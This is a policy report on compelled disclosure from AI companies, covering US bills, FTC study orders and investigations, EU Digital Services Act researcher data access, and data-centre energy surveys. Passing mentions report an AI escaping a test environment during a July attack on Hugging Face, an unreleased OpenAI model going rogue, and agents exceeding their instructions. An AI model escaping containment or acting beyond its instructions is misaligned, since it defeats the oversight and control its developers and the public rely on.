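Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, CNA reported, but its members had proposed several bills that would compel developers to disclose information. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of AI security. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow those frameworks. The bill uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, although the printed text appears to multiply 10 by 26,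 which is clearly an error.

Its definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even without a death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, if the regulator agreed that an escape from a test environment was a loss of control. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

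The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since been revising it. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Those disclosures could help show how developers use AI internally.

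Two other proposals followed in November and early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline that became a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues report that both, like Trahan's bill, would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, even though the June order rejected licensing.

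Narrower proposals would use different routes:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to send reports to the Commerce Secretary.
- A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- Senators have also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
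- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA, it would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but it would also override certain state laws, including some in California.

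Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas on that subject without a new law. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

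## The US Federal Trade Commission's study orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can already order companies, including AI developers, to answer questions under section 6(b) of its 1914 founding statute. The FTC (2025) says it can use this section for wide-ranging studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. The AI Office, by contrast, must usually connect its questions to a provider's compliance with the AI Act.

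The Commission can require annual reports, special reports or written answers about a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and its relations with other companies and people. The statute covers most businesses other than banks, federal credit unions and common carriers such as railways, so the Commission could question large employers that use AI as well as the companies that develop it.

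### How a study order works

The commissioners first vote on a resolution that sets the subject and authorises staff to compel answers. Staff then write the questions and serve an order on each company. In its 2025 study of chatbots, the Commission gave companies 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A company can ask for more time, or petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the order.

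A company that still doesn't answer receives a notice of default. After another 30 days it owes a penalty for each day of delay, and the Commission can ask a federal court to order it to comply. The statute originally set the penalty at $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it only to several hundred dollars. At $700 a day, a year's refusal would cost about $256,000, a trivial sum for a large AI developer. The court order is the more serious threat, because a company that disobeys it is in contempt. Wilfully making a false statement in a report is a crime.

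Section 6(f) lets the Commission publish what it learns when this serves the public interest, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. The Commission may share confidential material with law enforcement agencies. The section does not similarly allow it to share this material with statistical offices or universities, so outside researchers normally have to wait for the staff report, which the commissioners vote on before release.

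The Paperwork Reduction Act also helps keep these studies small. It requires an agency to invite public comment and obtain approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more companies the same questions. Both of the Commission's AI studies covered fewer than ten companies. A study as broad as the AI Office's first round of requests, which went to more than 30 companies, would need White House approval.

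### The Morton Salt test

If a company fights an order in court, judges apply a test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded reports to show that they had complied. The Supreme Court sided with the Commission, holding that such a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

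The Commission does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The Court said that an agency could check whether corporate behaviour was lawful and in the public interest even if its only motive was "official curiosity". It also warned that an inquiry could be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter under investigation, that it exceeded the agency's power.

Suppose the commissioners authorised a study of how chatbots affect children. An order for each company's monthly number of users under 18, and the number of their conversations that its filters had flagged for self-harm, would very probably pass the test. An order for the full text of every conversation would be much easier to challenge.

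Courts have sometimes found that the Commission lacked authority for an inquiry. In *Federal Trade Commission v. W Turner* (OpenJurist), an appeals court held that the Commission could not investigate a potential defendant's assets to find out whether a lawsuit for damages would be worth bringing, because Congress had not given it investigative power for that purpose. The Commission has a stronger claim to authority for a study of AI's effects on consumers or competition, though companies could still object on free speech or trade secret grounds.

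### The 2024 study of AI partnerships

The Commission opened its first AI study on 25 January 2024, with orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Lina Khan, the Commission's chair at the time, wanted to know whether the partnerships let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). An FTC post put the total investment at more than $20 billion and noted that all three investors also developed AI, so they were competing with the companies they funded.

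The FTC published its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on 17 January 2025, almost a year after the orders. It disclosed the general terms of the deals. The investors received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

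Staff identified several risks to competition. According to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025), one was that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing resources and engineering talent. The deals could also make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider, and give the investors sensitive information that their rivals could not obtain.

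The Commission redacted the public version of the report and did not release the companies' answers, so readers could not check the staff's conclusions against the contracts. The report also does not assess whether anyone broke the law. This may have made it easier to publish, since the Commission did not have to prove a case first.

The report is valuable to someone studying who controls AI development, because outsiders had seen only parts of these agreements. It contains little about how people used the models, which was not the subject of the study. It also describes the partnerships at a single point in time. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated theirs in October 2025, and the Commission's account will become less useful without a new study.

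The release came three days before President Trump took office. If staff had needed a few more weeks, a different majority would have decided whether to publish their findings. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican commissioner whom Trump then made chairman, dissented from part of the report. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he wrote that AI could be "a driving force" for innovation and economic growth.

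### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

Under Ferguson, the Commission used the same power to study chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Melissa Holyoak, another Republican commissioner, had already called for a market study of the chatbots' effects on children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the commissioners approved the orders unanimously.

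The Commission announced the study on 11 September 2025. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* names the seven recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the orders reached six corporate groups. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb and the Commission's own announcement, the orders asked how each company:

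- made money from users' engagement;
- processed what users typed and generated the replies;
- developed and approved its chatbot characters;
- measured, tested and monitored harmful effects before and after release;
- reduced those effects, particularly for children;
- informed users and parents about a chatbot's features, intended audience and risks;
- enforced its own rules, including age limits;
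- used or shared personal information from conversations.

These questions are much closer to what a monitoring body would ask than those in the partnership study. They cover ordinary harms that fall below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53, and they link a company's safety practices to its income. If Meta and Character Technologies measured harm differently, for instance, staff could use their answers to design a common measure.

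The Commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, nearly 15 months after it sent the orders. The study may still be under way. In December 2020 the Commission ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they used personal data, and staff did not publish their report until September 2024. At the same pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

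In January 2026 a lawyer at Normand PLLC requested the Commission's internal records on AI-related harm to children, including forecasts and staff assessments of the risk. The firm represents Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Law Street Media suggests that the firm was preparing for future cases, in which such records could help show that companies knew of the danger.

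Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, moved faster than the FTC. It sent legal notices to four companion services in October 2025 and published a report on their answers in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that none of the four had meaningful age checks and that most did not refer users who discussed suicide or self-harm to support services. eSafety named each company, so parents could use the findings immediately.

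eSafety also published an estimate that around 200,000 Australian children had used an AI companion, which gave readers some idea of how many children the weak safeguards might affect. The comparison with the FTC is imperfect because eSafety questioned fewer and mostly smaller companies. But it does suggest that the American delay comes from how the Commission conducts its studies, not from compulsory questions as such.

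### The 2026 inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI could pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. The official told Reuters that the attack had made the matter more urgent.

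Despite its breadth, this probe is a law-enforcement investigation, not a third study. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. According to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), the Commission is using civil investigative demands, which it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. The Commission's memo states that its consumer protection staff may use only these demands, though press reports often call them subpoenas.

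| | Study order under section 6(b) | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Can support a general study without a suspected violation | Investigating a possible violation |
| What the Commission can demand | Reports and written answers | Documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony |
| What the public usually sees | A staff report, if the commissioners release one | Little, unless the Commission brings or settles a case |
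| Use in AI | Partnerships in 2024; companion chatbots in 2025 | Safety incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 |

The Commission sent the first demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The Commission could use these to compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. Curi's source said demands to outside organisations would follow.

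*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* had suggested that the companies might have to testify before Congress. This seems to be a mistake, since the other accounts describe testimony in the Commission's own investigation.

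Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that by 4 November the Commission had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. No later step appears to have become public by early December. The Commission normally keeps investigations confidential, and the public has learned about this one mainly from officials, unnamed sources and Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its application to sell shares to the public that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

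The documents could show how incidents happened in more detail than either company has published, but the Commission is collecting them for a possible case. Ferguson had already said in September that logs showed the AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That conclusion supports his view that developers should be liable for the damage and could lead staff to focus on who gave the instructions. A monitoring body would also want to know how often agents exceeded their instructions in cases that harmed nobody.

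Demands on METR could also lead developers to share fewer records with outside groups in later voluntary investigations, if they expect the Commission to obtain those records from the groups.

Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the causes. This could give the government regular reports instead of one large set of documents. But Curi does not name a statute behind the requirement, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for failing to report.

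### Section 6(b) as an instrument of monitoring

Section 6(b) is a statute, so it is more durable than Biden's reporting order. It is also flexible, because the FTC can apply it to a new subject without permission from Congress. Khan used it to examine the market power of technology companies, and Ferguson used it to examine children's safety.

The weakness of these orders is that each study depends on a new decision by the commissioners, who choose whom to question and whether to publish the results. The Commission has five seats, but Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that it has only two members, both Republicans. Trump removed the two Democrats in 2025, which increased White House control over the agency. A president who wanted to promote AI could discourage a study of job losses without changing the law. The evidence that politics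 has held the Commission back is mixed so far. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, but his Commission has investigated two of the leading developers.

The Commission could rely less on one-off studies by using its power to require annual reports. It did something similar in the 1970s, when it ordered several hundred large manufacturers to report sales, costs and profits for each line of business. Many companies challenged the orders in court, and a federal appeals court upheld them in 1978. The Commission collected figures for 1974 to 1977 and later ended the programme.

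Congress protected the confidentiality of these reports. According to the text of the law on CustomsMobile, a website for importers, only designated sworn officials may examine an individual company's report. The Commission may use the information only for statistics and may not publish data that identify a company.

The FTC could ask every large developer to file an annual AI return giving its number of users, the main uses of its models, and the number and type of safety incidents. The existing protection covers the line-of-business programme, so Congress might have to extend it to the new return. If ten or more companies had to answer, the White House would have to approve the questions.

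## Researchers' right to platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, researchers can choose what to study, whereas the FTC's commissioners choose what that agency studies. A regulator can then order a company to give the researchers the data. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. There are 28 of them, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to be designated, on 31 August 2026.

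Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever access platforms chose to offer, as Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Platforms have since been restricting access to stop rival AI developers from training on their data without permission, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025).

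### Who can ask for what

Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, provides for three kinds of access.

| Who asks | What they can obtain | What they may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission, or the regulator in the country where the company is based | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how the company's algorithms work and how it tests them | Monitoring and assessing compliance with the DSA |
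| Vetted researchers, through that national regulator | Data that only the company holds | Research on systemic risks in the EU and on how well the company reduces them |
| Other independent researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, directly from the company | Data that is already publicly accessible on the service | Research on systemic risks in the EU |

Article 40 limits regulators' use of data more tightly than researchers' use. Regulators may use the data only to judge whether the company follows the DSA, while vetted researchers can use it to study a risk without asking whether anyone has broken a rule.

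The DSA also defines systemic risk differently from the AI Act, which ties the term to the abilities of the most advanced models. Article 34 of the DSA covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism. It also covers negative effects on public debate, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. A monitoring body would want to track most of these, but the list omits jobs, productivity and energy use. A labour economist would therefore have trouble using Article 40 to find out how much office work ChatGPT does.

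### How a vetted application works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission.

A researcher first has to work out what data the company holds. The delegated act requires each company to publish an overview of its data, and the act's recitals give examples of data a researcher might request, including the results of tests on new features. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who found the overviews underdeveloped and highly superficial. A researcher may therefore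 have to guess what a company records, and may ask for it by the wrong name.

The application must then satisfy seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. The applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who is paying for the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate;
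- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them;
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

Researchers outside the EU can apply too. EU law defines a research organisation as a university, or a non-profit or public-interest body whose main aim is research. A public institute that monitors AI could probably qualify, but a newspaper could not. A statistical office might have to apply with a university.

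Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that helps enforce the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the company is based makes the final decision on a researcher's application. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. For most of the largest services, including ChatGPT, the deciding coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán in Dublin. It accepts documents only in English or Irish, and it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator because it expects many applications.

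The delegated act gives the deciding coordinator 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to reject the application or send the company a "reasoned request", which is a binding order to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of giving access, or other data that would be sufficient for the research. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

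If the two sides still disagree, they can go to mediation. The law firm Matheson warns in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that a company that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may have to appeal quickly against the request itself.

The coordinator also decides how the researcher will access the data. A harmless table of totals might go to the university as a file. For sensitive records, the coordinator can require researchers to run their analysis on a secure system and take away only the results. The company has to explain what its variables mean. Coimisiún na Meán keeps checking that the researcher meets the conditions, and can end the access if they don't.

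### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The DSA already required OpenAI to publish user numbers for ChatGPT's search function every six months. OpenAI reported about 41 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million for the six months to September. The figure for the six months to March 2026 was 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Outsiders can therefore track the adoption of an AI product over time, and OpenAI cannot legally stop publishing the figures while the duty applies.

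In spring 2026, the European Commission said that ChatGPT should count as a very large search engine. It made the formal designation on 31 August, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to give researchers access to data, assess and reduce systemic risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, twice the AI Act's percentage for refusing an information request.

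It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web. Many conversations involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most of these conversations. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the stricter rules should apply to the answer, but they may not apply to a follow-up discussion about whom to vote for.

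The Danish politician Christel Schaldemose, who helped shape the DSA in the European Parliament, has a similar concern. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* quotes her telling Politico that ChatGPT carries risks that the strictest duties don't cover.

There is a reasonable argument for wider coverage. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Article 34 also requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be such a system. The Commission has said that it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function is covered.

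The wider reading seems more practical, because users can switch between searching and chatting within one conversation, and the same model writes both kinds of answer. But the Commission chose the search engine category, and OpenAI could argue that a chat without a search falls outside it, just as a private message is not part of a social network's public feed. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that Snapchat's designation covers its social networking features but not its messaging service. No court has ruled on the point for ChatGPT, and the duties do not yet apply.

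### Applications so far

National coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the delegated act entered into force. According to the European Commission, most sought social media platforms' data on risks such as illegal content. The total is modest for the whole EU, given that 116 researchers had answered Coimisiún na Meán's survey on their plans and needs a year earlier.

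The applications had produced little or no data. Matheson reported around June that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet ordered any company to provide data to a vetted researcher and had reportedly rejected one application. According to Bruns' notes, Weller said in mid-September that coordinators had approved none of the applications.

Twelve days before Weller's talk, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, was already using its vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. This conflicts with Weller's account. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data, which would make Weller right, though neither account settles this.

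The delay is partly because the system is new. Coordinators have to assess privacy law, trade secrets and the merits of a research plan, and Weller described several rounds of questions before they would consider approval. Researchers also have to apply separately for each platform, which slows comparisons. By contrast, the AI Office received answers to all its security questions within about 11 weeks of sending them, although it wanted the information for its own use and did not have to protect users' personal data while sharing it with a university.

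A coordinator may be right to be stricter, since a research team that leaked thousands of private messages would seriously harm the people concerned and give companies a strong argument against every later request. Still, a monitoring body cannot yet learn anything about systemic risks from a mechanism that had apparently approved nobody after almost 11 months.

### The Commission's decision against X

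The Commission has enforced the right to public data more forcefully. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Gulf News' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* attributes the fine to breaches of transparency obligations and other violations.

The Commission found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping (using software to copy information from web pages). It also found that X's procedure for requesting the data put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The Commission's other two main findings were that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and that its archive of advertisements was inadequate.

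The case shows that the Commission can fine a company for obstructing research, but the decision came almost two years after formal proceedings opened in December 2023, too late to help a researcher studying an election in 2024. The case concerned public posts, so it does not show how the Commission would respond if a company resisted a request for private data.

Public data is less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine nevertheless expect Article 40 to give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A team could try to use this right to ask ChatGPT the same questions about an election every day and record which sources it cites. OpenAI's terms forbid automated extraction of its models' output, much as X's terms forbade scraping. The X decision did not have to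 address whether answers that ChatGPT generates for one user count as public data.

### A hypothetical request about emotional dependence

Suppose a Dutch university wants to know whether emotional dependence on ChatGPT is becoming more common among teenagers. Mental wellbeing and the protection of minors are both on the DSA's list of risks, so the subject clearly qualifies. The researchers ask for weekly figures for the EU as a whole over 26 weeks, in four age bands: 13–17, 18–24, 25–44, and 45 and over. For each week and age band they want:

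- the total number of conversations;
- the number that showed signs of emotional dependence;
- the number of different users in each group;
- the definition and version of the software that identified the signs.

The first three items come to only 312 numbers, so the request is much easier to justify as proportionate than a demand for the conversations. The totals would let the researchers calculate rates.

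OpenAI could object that it does not have such data. Article 40 gives access to existing data, and a coordinator would probably struggle to make a company build a new measuring tool for a university. The objection would be weak for emotional attachment, because OpenAI published an estimate in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It would be stronger for users' ages, because some children lie about their age and the company may only have an estimate.

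Confidentiality would be a more promising objection. The total number of conversations in each age band is valuable to competitors, and a detailed description of the detection software might help people evade the company's safeguards. OpenAI could offer a rate per 10,000 conversations instead of the totals, and let the researchers read the technical description in a secure environment. The researchers could still follow the trend, but they would not know how many teenagers it affected.

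The privacy risk depends on how much detail the researchers need. EU-wide totals identify nobody if the groups are large, and the company could combine several weeks of data when a group is too small. But the researchers would also want to check whether the software is accurate, which requires someone to read conversations. Messages about loneliness or mental illness can reveal health information, which EU data protection law protects especially strictly. The university would have to assess the risks to users beforehand, and would probably have to examine a small sample in a secure environment, with names and other personal details removed.

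This check is worth doing because emotional dependence is rare. If 150 out of 100,000 conversations show real signs of it, software that finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 120 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. If real cases then doubled to 300, total flags would rise by only about 11%. A newspaper could report the uncorrected figures as reassuring even though the problem had become twice as common.

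OpenAI says it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, and people may be more likely to delete embarrassing conversations. If the company counted the signs of dependence only after the request arrived, it would miss some of them. The researchers would do better to ask for counts OpenAI made around the time of the chats, along with the dates of any software changes.

The most serious objection would be that these conversations fall outside the designation, because somebody seeking comfort from a chatbot is seldom searching the web. That objection is not one of the two grounds on which a company can ask for changes to a request. OpenAI would probably have to challenge the whole request under Irish law, and the Irish courts might then decide how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. The researchers could ask for separate figures for conversations with and without a web search.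 If they lost, they would still have the figures for conversations with a web search, but these would be a poor guide to emotional dependence.

Even without an appeal, the data would arrive slowly. If the university applied on 4 January 2027 and the coordinator used all its 80 working days, the request would reach OpenAI in late April or, allowing for public holidays, early May. A dispute over changes to the request could take another month before mediation began. The researchers would then have half a year of figures for one chatbot. They could not add Claude or a smaller companion service unless the Commission had designated it, and they would need a new justification to continue the series after the project ended.

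## Compulsory statistics on data-centre energy and AI-related job losses

A legal power to compel data only from AI developers would not show how much electricity AI uses or how many people have lost their jobs to it. Developers often rent computers from cloud companies, whose data centres also run email, online shops and other developers' models, and the data centre's operator holds the meter readings. A developer's usage data can suggest which occupations are changing, but employers hold the payrolls and the records of hiring and dismissals. Statistical agencies can question a much wider range of companies, and some have begun to ask about AI.

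### How the US Energy Information Administration can compel answers

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, can compel businesses engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" to answer surveys under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. Large data centres count as major energy consumers. Refusing to answer carries a civil penalty of more than $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation, compared with several hundred dollars for ignoring an FTC study order. Like the FTC, the EIA needs White House approval before it questions ten or more companies.

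In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) obtained emergency approval for a compulsory monthly survey of 82 cryptocurrency mining companies, without the usual public comment. The EIA had estimated that cryptocurrency mining, which uses warehouses full of computers, consumed between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. It argued that a rising bitcoin price could increase mining and strain the grid during cold weather.

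Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued in February. They claimed that the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and within about a week the EIA settled. It agreed to destroy the answers it had received and start again with public comment.

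The dispute was mainly about the emergency procedure, so it left the EIA's power to compel answers intact. But the agency lost its data for the winter it had been worried about. An authority that wants figures quickly may do better to get an ordinary survey approved in advance than to rely on an emergency exception.

### The data-centre survey planned for 2027

The EIA has been more cautious with data centres. On 25 March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies, two online in Texas and Washington state and one by interview in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies in these areas and asked each to report on at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centres. A company could also choose to report only on its most efficient site.

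The EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, defended the pilots in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren in April. EIA (2026) called them a necessary step towards a "nationwide mandatory survey" and planned a second group, in at least three more states, by the end of September. The pilots covered annual electricity use, power generated on site, cooling, servers and the age and size of buildings. They also covered power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A site that uses 12 gigawatt-hours to supply its computers with 10 scores 1.2, and a lower score means less energy used for cooling and other overheads.

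On 27 November the EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours, at a total cost of $1.16 million. That is roughly $830 per response, which is trivial for the owner of a building that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

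It is not yet certain that operators will have to answer. Abbey's letter promised a compulsory survey and the 1974 Act permits one, but Voltgrid News notes that the November notice does not state whether answers are mandatory. The notice also doesn't list the questions. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the White House must then approve the form. If it does, the EIA will run the survey in 2027 and ask about energy use in 2026.

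Until then, researchers have to estimate consumption from external evidence. A Harvard-led study published in November 2026 identified 403 "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, from their locations and building footprints. It estimated that they use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.8% of US consumption, with a range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours depending on how heavily the sites run, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study*.

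Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* reports that the data centres in one study accounted for about 15% of electricity sales in Virginia. Dominion Energy, the state's largest supplier, has estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The figures are compatible because Dominion counted only its own sales and did not limit its count to the hyperscale sites that the researchers could verify. But an official planning new power lines would want to know how much of the gap comes from smaller data centres, from growth since the study period, and from error.

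Electricity suppliers could provide a second set of figures. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Act is mainly about permits for construction projects, but it also directs the EIA to collect data on large computing sites (Institute for Energy Research, *Permitting Reform Is Passed with Votes of Both Democrats and Republicans*). To do this, the EIA must revise Form 861, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Suppliers already have to file that form every year, but they generally divide their customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport.

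The EIA could use Form 861 to check operators' answers, because a supplier has little reason to hide how much electricity it sold to a data centre. If operators in one area reported buying 300 gigawatt-hours and their supplier reported selling them 400, the agency would know something was missing. The supplier's figures would leave out electricity that a data centre generates for itself, which only the operator can report.

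Neither form is likely to show how much of the electricity goes to AI. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the bill as released in September, explains that the bill's reporting section covered sites used for AI, cloud computing, data hosting and cryptocurrency. An operator that rents out servers may not know what its customers run on them. The EIA would also need figures from developers to separate AI's electricity use from the rest.

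### The EU's compulsory database

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that sets out the details require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

| | US Form EIA-872, as proposed | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre covered | 1 megawatt | 500 kilowatts |
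| Duty to answer | Planned, but not confirmed in the November notice | Yes, with exceptions for defence and civil protection |
| Content | Energy consumption, and physical and operating characteristics that affect it | Energy and water use, renewable energy, reuse of waste heat, floor area, temperature settings and data traffic |
| What the public sees | National statistics | Totals and averages for each country and the EU |

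Only about 36% of the data centres covered reported in the first round, according to a technical report that the European Commission published in 2025. Countries had until October 2025 to write most of the directive into national law, more than a year after the first reports were due, so many operators may not have faced a penalty for not reporting. National authorities also lacked complete lists of the data centres that should have reported, which made it hard to send reminders.

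*Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports an even lower response rate in Texas, where fewer than a third of companies answered when a state agency asked how much water data centres use for cooling. The European result suggests that making a survey compulsory does little if the authority does not know whom to ask or cannot penalise companies that fail to answer.

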